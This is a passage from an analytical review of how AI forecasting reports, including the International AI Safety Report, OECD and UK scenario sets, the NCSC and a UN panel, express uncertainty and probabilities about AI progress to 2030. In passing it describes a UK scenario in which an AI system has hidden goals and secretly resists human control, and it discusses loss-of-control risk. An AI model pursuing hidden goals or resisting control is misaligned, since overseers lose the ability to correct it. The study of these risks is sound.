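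Answers from 18 people are limited evidence of what experts in general think. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth- and fifth-lowest, so one person can move it noticeably. If METR had drawn the eight at random from all experts in AI forecasting, the range from their second-lowest answer to their second-highest would contain the true median of that wider group about 93% of the time. That range could be almost uselessly wide, since participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. But METR invited people with relevant experience rather than drawing them at random. Only one of them had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warned that they did not represent AI experts in general.

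The pilot is therefore weak evidence that the chance of rapid acceleration is near 20% or near 8%. It is better evidence of why informed people disagree and which results would change their minds. A government could act on this now by funding tests of month-long research projects. METR called the results only suggestive and wanted to understand the disagreement better before running a larger survey. Bengio and colleagues should have printed the sample size beside the medians.

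Long-range risk forecasts can be tied to results that arrive sooner. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. They predicted the results of a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with molecular biology laboratory work, then said how the results changed their views on biological risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a one-year survey by the AI Digest, which covered subjects ranging from test scores to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Both approaches can show which forecasters deserve more trust on near-term questions, though they can't establish how likely a catastrophe is by 2040.

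### Why platforms are less prominent

All the probabilities in Bengio and colleagues' chapter on 2030 come from recruited groups. They attribute no figure to Metaculus or to a prediction market, a site where people bet on events. If a contract on such a site pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, the price implies a probability of about 30%.

Prediction platforms still affect the chapter indirectly. LEAP's organisers take some of their questions from them, and some of the superforecasters quoted in the international report qualified through their results on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most of the others qualified in a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran to find people who could predict wars and elections.

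Bengio and colleagues don't explain why they preferred recruited groups, but some reasons seem likely. An official report can describe LEAP's members as experts and list their fields, while platform users are volunteers who may be anonymous. Platform estimates change daily, so a printed figure would soon differ from the one on the site. Murphy and colleagues also published a long paper with their methods, limitations and participants' written reasons, which fits the International Report's standards for sources much better than a web page showing an estimate.

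These are good reasons to trust the sampling, but they are not evidence that the forecasts are accurate. A platform with years of settled questions may have a better record than a new panel of famous people, and its forecasters can update their estimates within hours of a new model's release. Platforms also have weaknesses, including disputes over how to settle questions and low participation on obscure ones. For questions about the next year, a report could usefully print a dated platform estimate next to the panel's median. For 2030 and beyond, neither source has much of a record yet, and the case for the panel is stronger because its members explain their reasoning.

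### Forecasts made by AI

Report writers may soon have to decide whether to use AI forecasts. Metaculus runs contests in which AI forecasters, or bots, answer the same questions as professional human forecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, the professionals led by 11 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals were still ahead of individual bots on the leaderboard when the review appeared.

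These contests are better evidence than backtests, which ask a model about past events, because the answers don't exist yet when the model makes its forecasts. In a backtest, the model may have seen the answer in its training data or may find it through a web search. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists this as a reason to distrust several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

ForecastBench is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute said in July 2026 that AI had matched superforecasters on this test. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in superforecasters' reputation, but the objection is sound, since people might do better in 2026 than they did in 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined the test's prediction-market questions,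 where forecasters see the market price before they answer. Of the forecasters with enough settled questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. A bot could therefore get a very good score on these questions by copying the market price.

Bengio and colleagues include no AI-made forecasts in their chapter on 2030. This was reasonable, because when they were writing it in 2025, professional forecasters still had a large lead over AI on Metaculus. LEAP uses language models in a small role, to help human judges choose which written explanations should win prizes.

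The next edition will face a harder choice about whether to include forecasts made by AI. Bots can update their forecasts every day and repeat them under hundreds of different assumptions, while LEAP's experts take a median of 44 minutes to complete a survey. But a bot's success on questions that close within a few months is weak evidence that its forecasts for 2030 will be accurate. Bots built on similar models may also make the same mistakes, so ten bots that agree may not represent ten independent opinions. On questions about AI, a company's model may be forecasting the success of its own maker. The institute could put LEAP's questions to several bots now and score their forecasts alongside the experts' as the answers arrive. That would produce a track record to judge before any of the bots' forecasts appear in official reports.

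## Why do some reports offer scenarios without probabilities?

Scenario writers mostly don't estimate how likely each outcome is, as forecasting panels do, because a plan that works in every scenario is a good one whichever comes true. For example, a council could go ahead with a new school if it would be worth building even after the area's largest employer left. If it wouldn't be, the council might build it in two stages.

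The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three ways to use scenarios, none of which requires officials to decide which scenario is most likely. In a stress test, officials run a policy through every scenario and note where it fails. In backcasting, they choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also add a shock, such as safety checks that fail because nobody can test a very general AI system in all its possible uses.

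### How the OECD team built its four scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four courses that AI could take:

- **Progress stalls.** AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025 and still needs close human support, much as passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.
- **Progress slows.** AI becomes a useful assistant for clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days, but gains come more slowly, as they did in antibiotic discovery after the 1960s.
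- **Progress continues.** AI can do many professional computer tasks that take a person about a month, after gains as steady as those of Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades.
- **Progress accelerates.** AI matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks, after a speed-up like the one in DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020, when new methods cut costs at an increasing rate.

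The team reviewed research on AI's recent progress, its remaining weaknesses, and the supply of computing power, data and new algorithms, using information up to October 2025. They interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics, and the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios.

Hobbs and colleagues described AI's abilities in each scenario using the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, a set of nine five-point scales still in a trial version. The scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, learning and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotics. A score of 5 means roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. They chose hypothetical scores for 2030 to illustrate each scenario.

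They also extended METR's time horizons for seven kinds of task, with a different assumption about growth in each scenario. The table gives their results for software.

| Scenario | Indicator scores in 2030 | Assumption about time horizons | Software task length at 50% success, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 2 to 3 | Level off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours |
| Slows | 2 to 4 | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
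| Continues | 3 to 4 | Keep doubling every seven months | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 4 to 5 | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month |

Each day in the last column represents 24 hours of work. Hobbs and colleagues took 137 minutes as the 2025 horizon, and eight doublings from there give about 585 hours, or 24 such days. By METR's count of 167 working hours to a month, that is three and a half months of work, well beyond the month-long tasks in the scenario's written description.

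The timing of the acceleration scenario also depends on how much less time each doubling takes than the last, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". They assumed 10%, which puts the scenario in 2030. With 30%, it would arrive in 2027, with 3% in 2034, and with no speed-up in 2037. The team treated these extrapolations as one input among many, but the range shows that measurement contributed little to the 2030 date.

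The interview questions that Hobbs and colleagues list asked experts what level of performance they expected by 2030, what evidence there was for or against it, and when, if ever, AI would exceed people at most tasks. None asked for a probability. The experts' expectations matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, but they had low confidence in their predictions and all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included superintelligence by 2030 in that range, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios and that assigning likelihoods would be difficult.

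### What a historical analogue can show

An analogue shows that a technology has followed a curve of this shape before, and it suggests why. Aircraft speeds levelled off because drag rises sharply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed once researchers had made the easy discoveries that existing methods allowed. Officials can look for similar signs in AI, such as each improvement costing much more than the last.

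A historical example doesn't show that the same cause is at work in AI, or how often technologies behave this way. Hobbs and colleagues matched one example to each scenario, and each example's outcome was already known. There are so many technologies that someone could find an analogue for almost any curve. To estimate the chance of a stall, researchers would need to list many technologies that had improved quickly for a decade, then count how many stalled in the next five years.

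Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so engineers could build faster airliners, but few airlines could fly them profitably. If AI stalled in the same way, companies might stop selling better systems even though it was still technically possible to build them. The DNA example is an even looser comparison, because it concerns the cost of doing the same job, whereas the acceleration scenario is about AI doing jobs it couldn't do before.

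### From a working paper to the International Report

The OECD published the study as a working paper, with a notice that it should not be reported as the official view of the organisation or its members. In the February 2026 edition of the International Report, Bengio and colleagues introduce the scenarios as ones that "the OECD has developed" and don't repeat the notice, so a minister could easily think that the OECD's member governments had agreed on them.

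Bengio and colleagues kept each scenario's description, the path leading to it and its analogue. They left out the indicator scores, the arguments for and against each scenario, and eight variations, including one in which AI is very capable but has a poor memory. They also left out the finding that the experts' own expectations matched the two middle scenarios, although this was the paper's most useful information about likelihood and would have taken only a sentence to include.

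The two publications aren't independent, either. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine people, including Bengio, and received comments from members of the International Report's writing team. When both describe all four scenarios as plausible, that is best counted as one judgement.

### The British scenarios of 2023 and 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) contains scenarios that officials developed quickly for the Bletchley summit of November 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. It grouped 27 sources of uncertainty into five: how capable AI would be, who would control it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate.

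Two extreme outcomes for each of the five give 32 possible combinations. The office removed those that seemed incoherent or particularly implausible, which left 13. Experts then voted to help choose five scenarios that were diverse and interesting enough to be useful, rather than the most likely ones. "Plausible" meant only that the experts generally felt a scenario could happen.

The office also left out any largely favourable scenario. It wanted to test government policies, so it assumed no new action by the UK government and chose futures that would be difficult to handle. The serious problems in all five scenarios therefore do not indicate how likely a bad outcome is. CFG, a think tank, likewise chose the five scenarios in *The future of AI* for diversity as well as plausibility.

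The Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute and DSIT on the June 2026 set. Thirteen government departments and bodies took part in workshops, and 16 named outside experts gave advice or reviewed drafts. The experts included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper. The office made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty because AI could spread widely without replacing many workers.

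| 2023 scenario | Capability score | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability score | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 | Companies find new uses for AI even as progress slows |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 | More benefits from models that anyone can download |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 | Far more firms adopt AI |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | Take-Off | 5 | AI is much less safe, with hidden goals of its own |
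| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Augmented Growth (a new scenario) | 3 | AI mostly helps workers, and safety improves |

The office redefined the capability scale, so scores in the two sets aren't comparable. In 2023, the lowest score meant AI that responded to requests under human oversight. In 2026, it meant AI that writes nearly all code and can complete some tasks that would take an experienced person days. Even a score of 1 in the new set describes systems substantially more capable than those of June 2026.

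The newer British set therefore has no equivalent of the OECD paper's stalled scenario. The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihoods was outside the scope of its work, but leaving out a stall is a judgement about likelihood. One of its key findings is that AI capabilities will continue to increase. That is a reasonable prediction, although both sets include a statement that they are not predictions.

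### What "all plausible" leaves out

A minister who reads that four outcomes are all plausible learns that none is impossible, but not how much to spend on preparing for each. Without probabilities, the minister may treat the four OECD scenarios as having a 25% chance each. The British set has two scenarios with slower progress, two with continued progress and one with a take-off, so treating all five as equally likely would give slower progress a 40% chance, continued progress 40% and a take-off 20%. The writers intended neither set of odds, which result from how many scenarios they chose to include.

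If a report doesn't give probabilities, its users will weight the scenarios themselves. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 British scenarios for its own planning, it kept only the three with more capable AI. It argued that its main question was how the UK would use advanced AI, and it assumed that such AI would arrive. This was a sensible way to look for severe strains on the health service, but it effectively gave slower progress a weight of zero in that exercise. The department therefore didn't test what would happen if hospitals reorganised around AI that then fell short.

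An example shows when the odds matter. Suppose a ministry fears that AI will replace many office workers by 2030. It can do nothing, spend £5 million on plans and a small pilot, or spend £100 million on a full programme of retraining and income support. If AI progress accelerates, the pilot would avoid £500 million in losses and the full programme would avoid £1 billion. For simplicity, assume that neither would help in the other scenarios.

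expected net benefit = (probability of acceleration × losses avoided) − cost

| Option | Net benefit at a 2% chance | Net benefit at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £0 |
| Plans and pilot | £5 million | £145 million |
| Full programme | −£80 million | £200 million |

The ministry should choose the pilot if the chance of acceleration is 2%, and pay for the full programme if it is 30%. The full programme becomes the better choice above 19%. The pilot is better than doing nothing at any chance above 1%, so a minister who only thinks the scenario isn't far-fetched has enough reason to start it. The ministry can therefore use scenarios without probabilities to justify cheap precautions, but not to decide whether to pay for the expensive one.

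### The case against adding numbers

Defenders of scenarios reply that a made-up number would do more harm than no number. The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the full range of possible outcomes, and argues that more data or calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty. That claim is too strong, because the office rewrote its own scenarios after three years of new data, and measurements such as time horizons have made some futures look more or less likely.

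A better reason for caution is that nine people with low confidence in their predictions are a poor basis for a precise probability. If Hobbs and colleagues had printed 2% for acceleration, some officials would also have stopped reading that scenario, and people would probably have repeated the number without its caveats, as happened with the survey figures on extinction.

Putting a probability on a detailed story can also mislead readers. Take-Off includes an American public-private partnership that controls the leading AI systems, a nationalised AI sector in China, and an AI system that secretly resists human control. If a story has five independent details, each with a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of all five is only about 3%. A minister could mistake that figure for the chance of very advanced AI, which might be much higher.

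The British scenarios can also overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities wouldn't need to add up to 100%. They assume that the UK government takes no new action, an assumption the Government Office for Science called implausible in the earlier set. A probability for one of these scenarios would therefore be its chance if the government took no new action, and many readers would miss that condition.

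These objections are strong against giving a probability for each scenario's full story, but much weaker against giving one for AI reaching a broad level of capability. A panel could estimate the chance that AI will outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030, if the organisers defined a test for this. Bengio and colleagues include the METR pilot study's estimates for a related kind of speed-up in the same chapter as the OECD scenarios, but they don't connect these estimates to the acceleration scenario.

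The next edition should print a dated probability range from a named panel beside each level of capability, and leave the scenarios without probabilities. Even a wide range could be useful. The ministry could reject the full programme for now if the estimate were 5% to 15%. An estimate of 5% to 40% would leave that decision open, but the minister could start the pilot and ask the panel again in a year.

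## How do the reports word uncertainty, and where do they give no number?

The February 2026 edition of the International Report (Bengio et al.) rarely attaches a probability to a future event. It mostly expresses uncertainty in words, so readers have to judge from the wording how strong a claim is. One way is to ask what would have to happen for the claim to be wrong.

### What each caveat commits the writers to

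| Wording | Example from the 2026 edition | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | "If this trend continues", agents could finish software tasks lasting several days by 2030 | A mistake in the arithmetic |
| Attribution | "One study estimates" that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones | The study having found something else |
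| Range | The largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts | A figure outside the range |
| "Plausible" | It is "plausible" that progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate | Proof that one of these was never possible |
| Disagreement | "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts" on jobs | Agreement among economists |
| "Likely" | AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks" | Hard to say, since there is no date |

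The conditional is the safest wording. The writers can calculate the task length for 2030 from a starting length and a doubling time, and if the trend breaks in 2027, the sentence will be irrelevant but not wrong. Bengio and colleagues write in the main text that agents "could" complete these tasks if the trend continues, but in the summary box that they "will be able to". "Will" is more accurate because the result follows from the condition, whereas "could" suggests that agents might fall short even if the trend continued.

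Attributing a claim to one study is honest when the claim rests on one study, but it leaves readers unsure whether the writers believe it. The attribution can also get lost. In the section on 2030, Bengio and colleagues wrote that one study found agents could complete 30-minute software tasks about 80% of the time. In the list of key developments near the front, they wrote that agents can "now reliably complete some tasks" of about half an hour, without mentioning the study or the 80% figure. Yet they warn later that 80% is probably too low for many professional uses. A minister who reads only the first few pages will get a firmer claim than the evidence supports.

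Bengio and colleagues give a range for the power used by the largest training run, but don't state how likely the true figure is to fall inside it. If the figure turned out to be 20 gigawatts, nobody could tell whether that was a mild surprise or a serious failure of the method. Epoch AI, by contrast, states that its range for growth in training compute is a 90% confidence interval. Another range changes its meaning between the main text and the summary. In the main text, it describes uncertainty about past progress, because a 2024 study could not rule out efficiency gains anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year. The summary box uses the same range as a forecast, in which methods "are also projected to" improve by two to six times each year.

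"Plausible" commits the writers to very little, as the OECD scenarios showed. It can also exaggerate disagreement. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find human extinction from loss of control plausible, while others find such catastrophic outcomes implausible. Two experts who both put the chance at 3% could be counted as disagreeing if only one of them calls 3% plausible.

A statement that experts disagree is more useful when it includes the reason, because officials can then watch for evidence on the disputed point. For example, Bengio and colleagues explain that economists disagree about how AI will affect jobs partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

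"Likely" is the strongest word on the list, since the writers use it to give their own view of what will happen, as when they write that energy shortages will likely not prevent further growth in compute this decade. They also use it for facts about the present and the causes of past events. They give no percentage in any of these sentences, so one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 95%.

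### Where the projections stop

| Subject | What Bengio and colleagues give | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute and power | Growth rates and ranges | 2030 |
| Software tasks | Task length at 80% success, if the trend continues | 2030 |
| Mathematics test scores | An expert panel's median forecasts | 2030 |
| A sharp speed-up in AI progress | Two groups' median probabilities | The next few years |
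| Other scientific fields | "Could reach research-level performance", with no number | The next few years |
| Cyberattacks | Judgements about AI's part in recent trends | No dated projection |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Test results and small trials | No dated projection |
| Loss of control | Conditions that would make it possible | No probability or date |
| Employment | Share of jobs that AI could affect, and early studies | No overall forecast |
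| AI after 2030 | Brief remarks on possible shortages and ways around them | No projection |

The reports mostly give numbers for what goes into AI and how it performs on tests, and mostly use words for the harms that governments commissioned them to understand. Some of this is unavoidable, since researchers have measured compute for over a decade but there is no series of past losses of control to extrapolate from. However, several of the reasons Bengio and colleagues give for not projecting these harms also apply to things they do project.

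Bengio and colleagues' most general reason for giving no number is that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI will gain a specific capability. But this is also true of software and mathematics, where they give projections with caveats. They also observe that test scores are a poor guide to real-world performance, so even a perfect forecast of scores would leave the effects on society highly uncertain. This is a better reason, because it distinguishes forecasting FrontierMath scores from forecasting unemployment. They don't always maintain that distinction, though. In one passage they extend METR's trend, which is about test tasks, to "days-long projects", which sounds much more like a real job.

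The report says that projections for fields other than software "are scarce". That is a reasonable justification for a synthesis of existing research to give no number. Yet the same section says trend extrapolations suggest AI could reach research-level performance across specialised sciences within a few years. This is among the boldest claims in the section, but the report gives no figure and cites no study for it, noting only that forecasts remain uncertain.

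In a table in the section on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues make graded judgements about what AI has already done. They consider AI "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025, because AI is clearly capable of the work and several sources report that multiple attackers use it. They consider it "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. They think its contribution to the theft of data and passwords was limited and probably less important than other factors. The table is one of the edition's most useful treatments of uncertainty because it gives officials the grounds for the judgements as well as the judgements themselves.

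They don't extend these judgements into the future. They explain that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate. If nobody knows how many attacks AI caused last year, nobody can project a trend to 2030. But a conditional projection of AI's cyber skills was still possible, and would have been no weaker than the one for software. Bengio and colleagues chart AI's scores on four cyber tests over time, and the UK AI Security Institute was already estimating a doubling time for cyber tasks in November 2025.

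The reasons for giving no number are stronger for biological and chemical weapons. The most informative experiment would compare how well people can make a weapon with and without AI, but running it or publishing the results could break national security laws or international treaties. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and much of the other evidence is classified. Counting chips doesn't involve these problems. Extrapolating test scores wouldn't help much either. One model had already outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, so the open question is whether a novice with good advice could obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

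Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards because they "could not rule out" that their models would help novices develop weapons. A company could write that whether it thought the chance was 1% or 60%. The phrase describes what the company's tests failed to show, and it isn't an estimate of the risk.

On loss of control, they give no probability of their own and leave out those from the large survey of AI researchers. They explain that researchers have done little detailed modelling of how it might happen and don't agree on which capabilities an AI system would need. There is also too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories will carry over to more capable systems. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. They describe three things that would have to come together, which suggests this formula:

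chance of loss of control = chance of sufficient capabilities × chance that such a system would use them harmfully × chance that people deploy it where it can

Suppose the chance of sufficient capabilities by some date is 50%, and the other two chances could each be anywhere from 1% to 50%. Multiplying the three gives a result between 0.005% and 12.5%, a 2,500-fold range. Only the first chance can be estimated from anything like a measured trend, so Bengio and colleagues had good reason not to give a single figure.

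They could still have projected part of it. They write that the scenarios would probably require AI to work alone for long periods, that current agents can't do so, and that time horizons are growing rapidly. They don't project that growth here, although they extend the same trend to 2030 in the earlier chapter. A reader who sees only the section on loss of control won't learn that, on this trend, agents would be doing several days' work by the end of the decade.

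Bengio and colleagues give no employment forecast because the outcome depends on AI's capabilities, how fast firms adopt it and how institutions respond. Early results also conflict. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, while others found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. But Bengio and colleagues printed a forecast of AI's share of American electricity to one decimal place, although that share also depends on adoption, investment and government decisions. The main difference seems to be that the Forecasting Research Institute had given them a number for electricity.

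The decision to stop at 2030 is easier to defend. If the length of tasks that agents can finish kept doubling every seven months, from 30 minutes at the start of 2026, it would reach about 22,000 hours by the start of 2035, or roughly 11 years of full-time work. Too much could change in nine years for an official to plan with that figure.

### Scales that tie words to percentages

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also has to describe an uncertain future. In its 2010 guidance, it tells authors to treat *likelihood* and *confidence* separately. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence is how much the authors trust a finding, from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. For example, you can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.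 You might also give a team a 50% chance of winning a match when you've never heard of either side, but with very low confidence.

UK intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets their professional standards. American analysts have a similar set of terms in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The table lists the main terms, with approximate percentages for the UK.

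| IPCC | UK intelligence | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% |
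| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% |

The same word can mean different probabilities depending on who uses it. British and American analysts would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while an IPCC author would have to call it "more likely than not", which covers anything above 50%. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". In the UK, "likely" doesn't cover an event with a 95% chance, so an analyst who used the word for one would mislead the reader.

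The IPCC also combines likelihoods with conditional projections. In 2021 it wrote that the average global temperature in 2081–2100 would very likely be 1.0 to 1.8°C above late nineteenth-century levels if emissions were very low, and 3.3 to 5.7°C above them if emissions were very high. It stated how uncertain the warming was in each case, but didn't predict which course emissions would take.

Bengio and colleagues could also have given a range for software tasks. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days. Starting from 30 minutes at the beginning of 2026, that gives tasks of 34 to 223 hours four years later, or about four working days to more than five working weeks. Their phrase "several days" fits only the lower part of that range.

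Under the IPCC's guidance, authors who can't give a probability can give a range, an order of magnitude or just the direction of change. If they know even less, they describe the amount of evidence and the level of agreement. In an AI report, the wording for loss of control might be "limited evidence, low agreement". Such a phrase would let officials compare the state of knowledge across subjects and editions, though it wouldn't estimate the risk.

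### The UK yardstick applied to AI and cyberattacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, uses the PHIA yardstick whenever its analysts make a judgement or prediction. In its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a box headed "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?" explains the yardstick.

| Judgement for the period to 2027 | Term | Probability on the yardstick |
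|---|---|---|
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusions more effective | Almost certainly | 95–100% |
| More states and other groups will gain AI-enabled means of intrusion | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or don't change | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% |
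| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | 0–5% |

The NCSC judged fully automated attacks "unlikely", which on the yardstick means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three. Without the percentages, a busy executive might dismiss the risk, but a hospital or power company would be reckless to ignore a danger of that size. Nine months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. They gave no view on whether one would happen by any date, so their readers had less to plan with than the NCSC's.

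With a scale, readers can also check an assessment for consistency. The analysts see only a remote chance that everyone will have AI-enabled defences by 2027, and conclude that there will "almost certainly" be a divide between protected and unprotected systems. These judgements are consistent, because a remote chance is at most 5%, which leaves at least 95% for the opposite outcome. The analysts are inconsistent when they call fully automated attacks unlikely, which still leaves a chance of at least 25%, and then state as a certainty that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

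The scale makes the probability precise, but the analyst still has to describe an event that someone could check. Five of the six key judgements in the NCSC's assessment contain the words "almost certainly", and several of those are so broad that they could hardly turn out false. One is that insufficient cyber security will give capable attackers more opportunity to misuse AI. Another is that AI will make intrusions more frequent and intense, with no indication of how much. The analysts also warn that "technical surprise is likely", and if they expect surprises, they can be 95% sure only of things that would remain true despite those surprises.

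The NCSC also shows less of its evidence than the International Report does. Its analysts draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, but cite almost none of it. They don't attach confidence levels either, so a reader can't tell whether "unlikely" rests on a strong body of intelligence or on a few conversations. The International Report gives references that readers can follow but leaves them to guess the probabilities, which an ideal assessment would also give.

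American intelligence assessments also use a likelihood scale, but it doesn't necessarily cover what they say about the future. In the *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, the US intelligence community judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" refers to whether the strategy exists, and the sentence doesn't state how likely China is to succeed. For the more distant future, the US National Intelligence Council has used scenarios. Its *Global Trends 2040* (2021) describes five possible worlds without giving the odds of any of them.

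### How the UN panel writes about the future

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has no likelihood scale, although the IPCC, also a UN body, uses one. The panel's 40 members put their names to a "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point. Bengio, who chairs the International Report, also co-chairs the panel, and the panel uses some of the same caveats, but less carefully.

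The panel writes that the length of software tasks agents can handle has doubled every four to seven months, and that if this continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The panel gives no date or success rate, so its projection is vaguer than the one in the International Report. The range of doubling times also allows very different outcomes. Over three and a half years, task length would grow 64-fold with a seven-month doubling time and about 1,450-fold with a four-month doubling time.

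The panel also lists what it expects in the short, medium and long term, but gives no years. In the short term, it expects larger models and early agents that handle real tasks. In the medium term, it expects networks of cooperating agents and AI that can reason about causes. In the long term, it expects self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". The heading calls these trajectories "possible", but the section's main message is that the field is advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems". The International Report describes four paths, including rapid acceleration, a slowdown and a stall. The UN panel mentions shortages of energy and good data, but doesn't include a path in which they halt progress. A government that read only the UN document could easily conclude that self-improving AI is expected and that only its timing is uncertain.

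The panel is more informative on economics, where it presents rival forecasts. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% to total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Others expect GDP to be 5% to 7% higher after the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel takes its central figure of about 1.2% a year by 2030 from a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. That figure rises to 1.9% or 2.0% if AI progresses rapidly.

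It is unclear what the 1.2% measures. The main text describes it as AI's contribution to productivity growth, but the footnote describes it as the economists' median forecast of productivity growth, apparently from all causes. If AI alone added 1.2% a year for ten years, productivity would end up almost 13% higher, an increase more than 12 times the cautious estimate. If 1.2% is total growth, AI's share of it could be very small. Careful wording of uncertainty doesn't help readers who can't tell which quantity is meant. Still, the survey shows that economists will give numbers for questions that depend on adoption and institutions, which weakens the International Report's case for giving no employment forecast.

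The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including AI's effects on jobs, economy-wide productivity and the risk of engineered pandemics. Loss of control is not among the examples. The panel writes that this risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, but it doesn't give a starting level. The IPCC's guidance would allow such a claim if the panel also stated its confidence. The panel could adopt a scale for expressing uncertainty before its next annual report, which is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

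### One sentence rewritten

The International Report's projection for software tasks is a good sentence to test, because it already contains a quantity and a date. Its writers would first have to decide what "several days" and "by 2030" mean. Suppose they chose three working days and the end of 2030. On the IPCC's scale, the sentence might read:

*By the end of 2030, AI agents will likely complete, 80% of the time, software test tasks that take a skilled person three working days (medium confidence).*

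A UK analyst might write:

*It is likely that, by the end of 2030, AI agents will complete such tasks 80% of the time.*

An American analyst could use the same word, "likely", but would have to put any statement of confidence in a separate sentence, because the directive doesn't allow mixing the two.

In each version the condition has gone, so the writers have to judge how likely the trend is to continue. They also need a view of what happens if it doesn't:

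overall chance = (chance the trend continues × chance of success if it does) + (chance it slows × chance of success if it does)

Suppose agents have a 95% chance of reaching three-day tasks if the trend continues or speeds up, and a 20% chance if it slows. These illustrative figures show how much the forecast depends on how likely the trend is to slow, a judgement the original sentence leaves out.

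| Chance the trend continues | Overall chance | IPCC term | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.5% | More likely than not | Likely |
| 70% | 72.5% | Likely | Likely |
| 90% | 87.5% | Likely | Highly likely |

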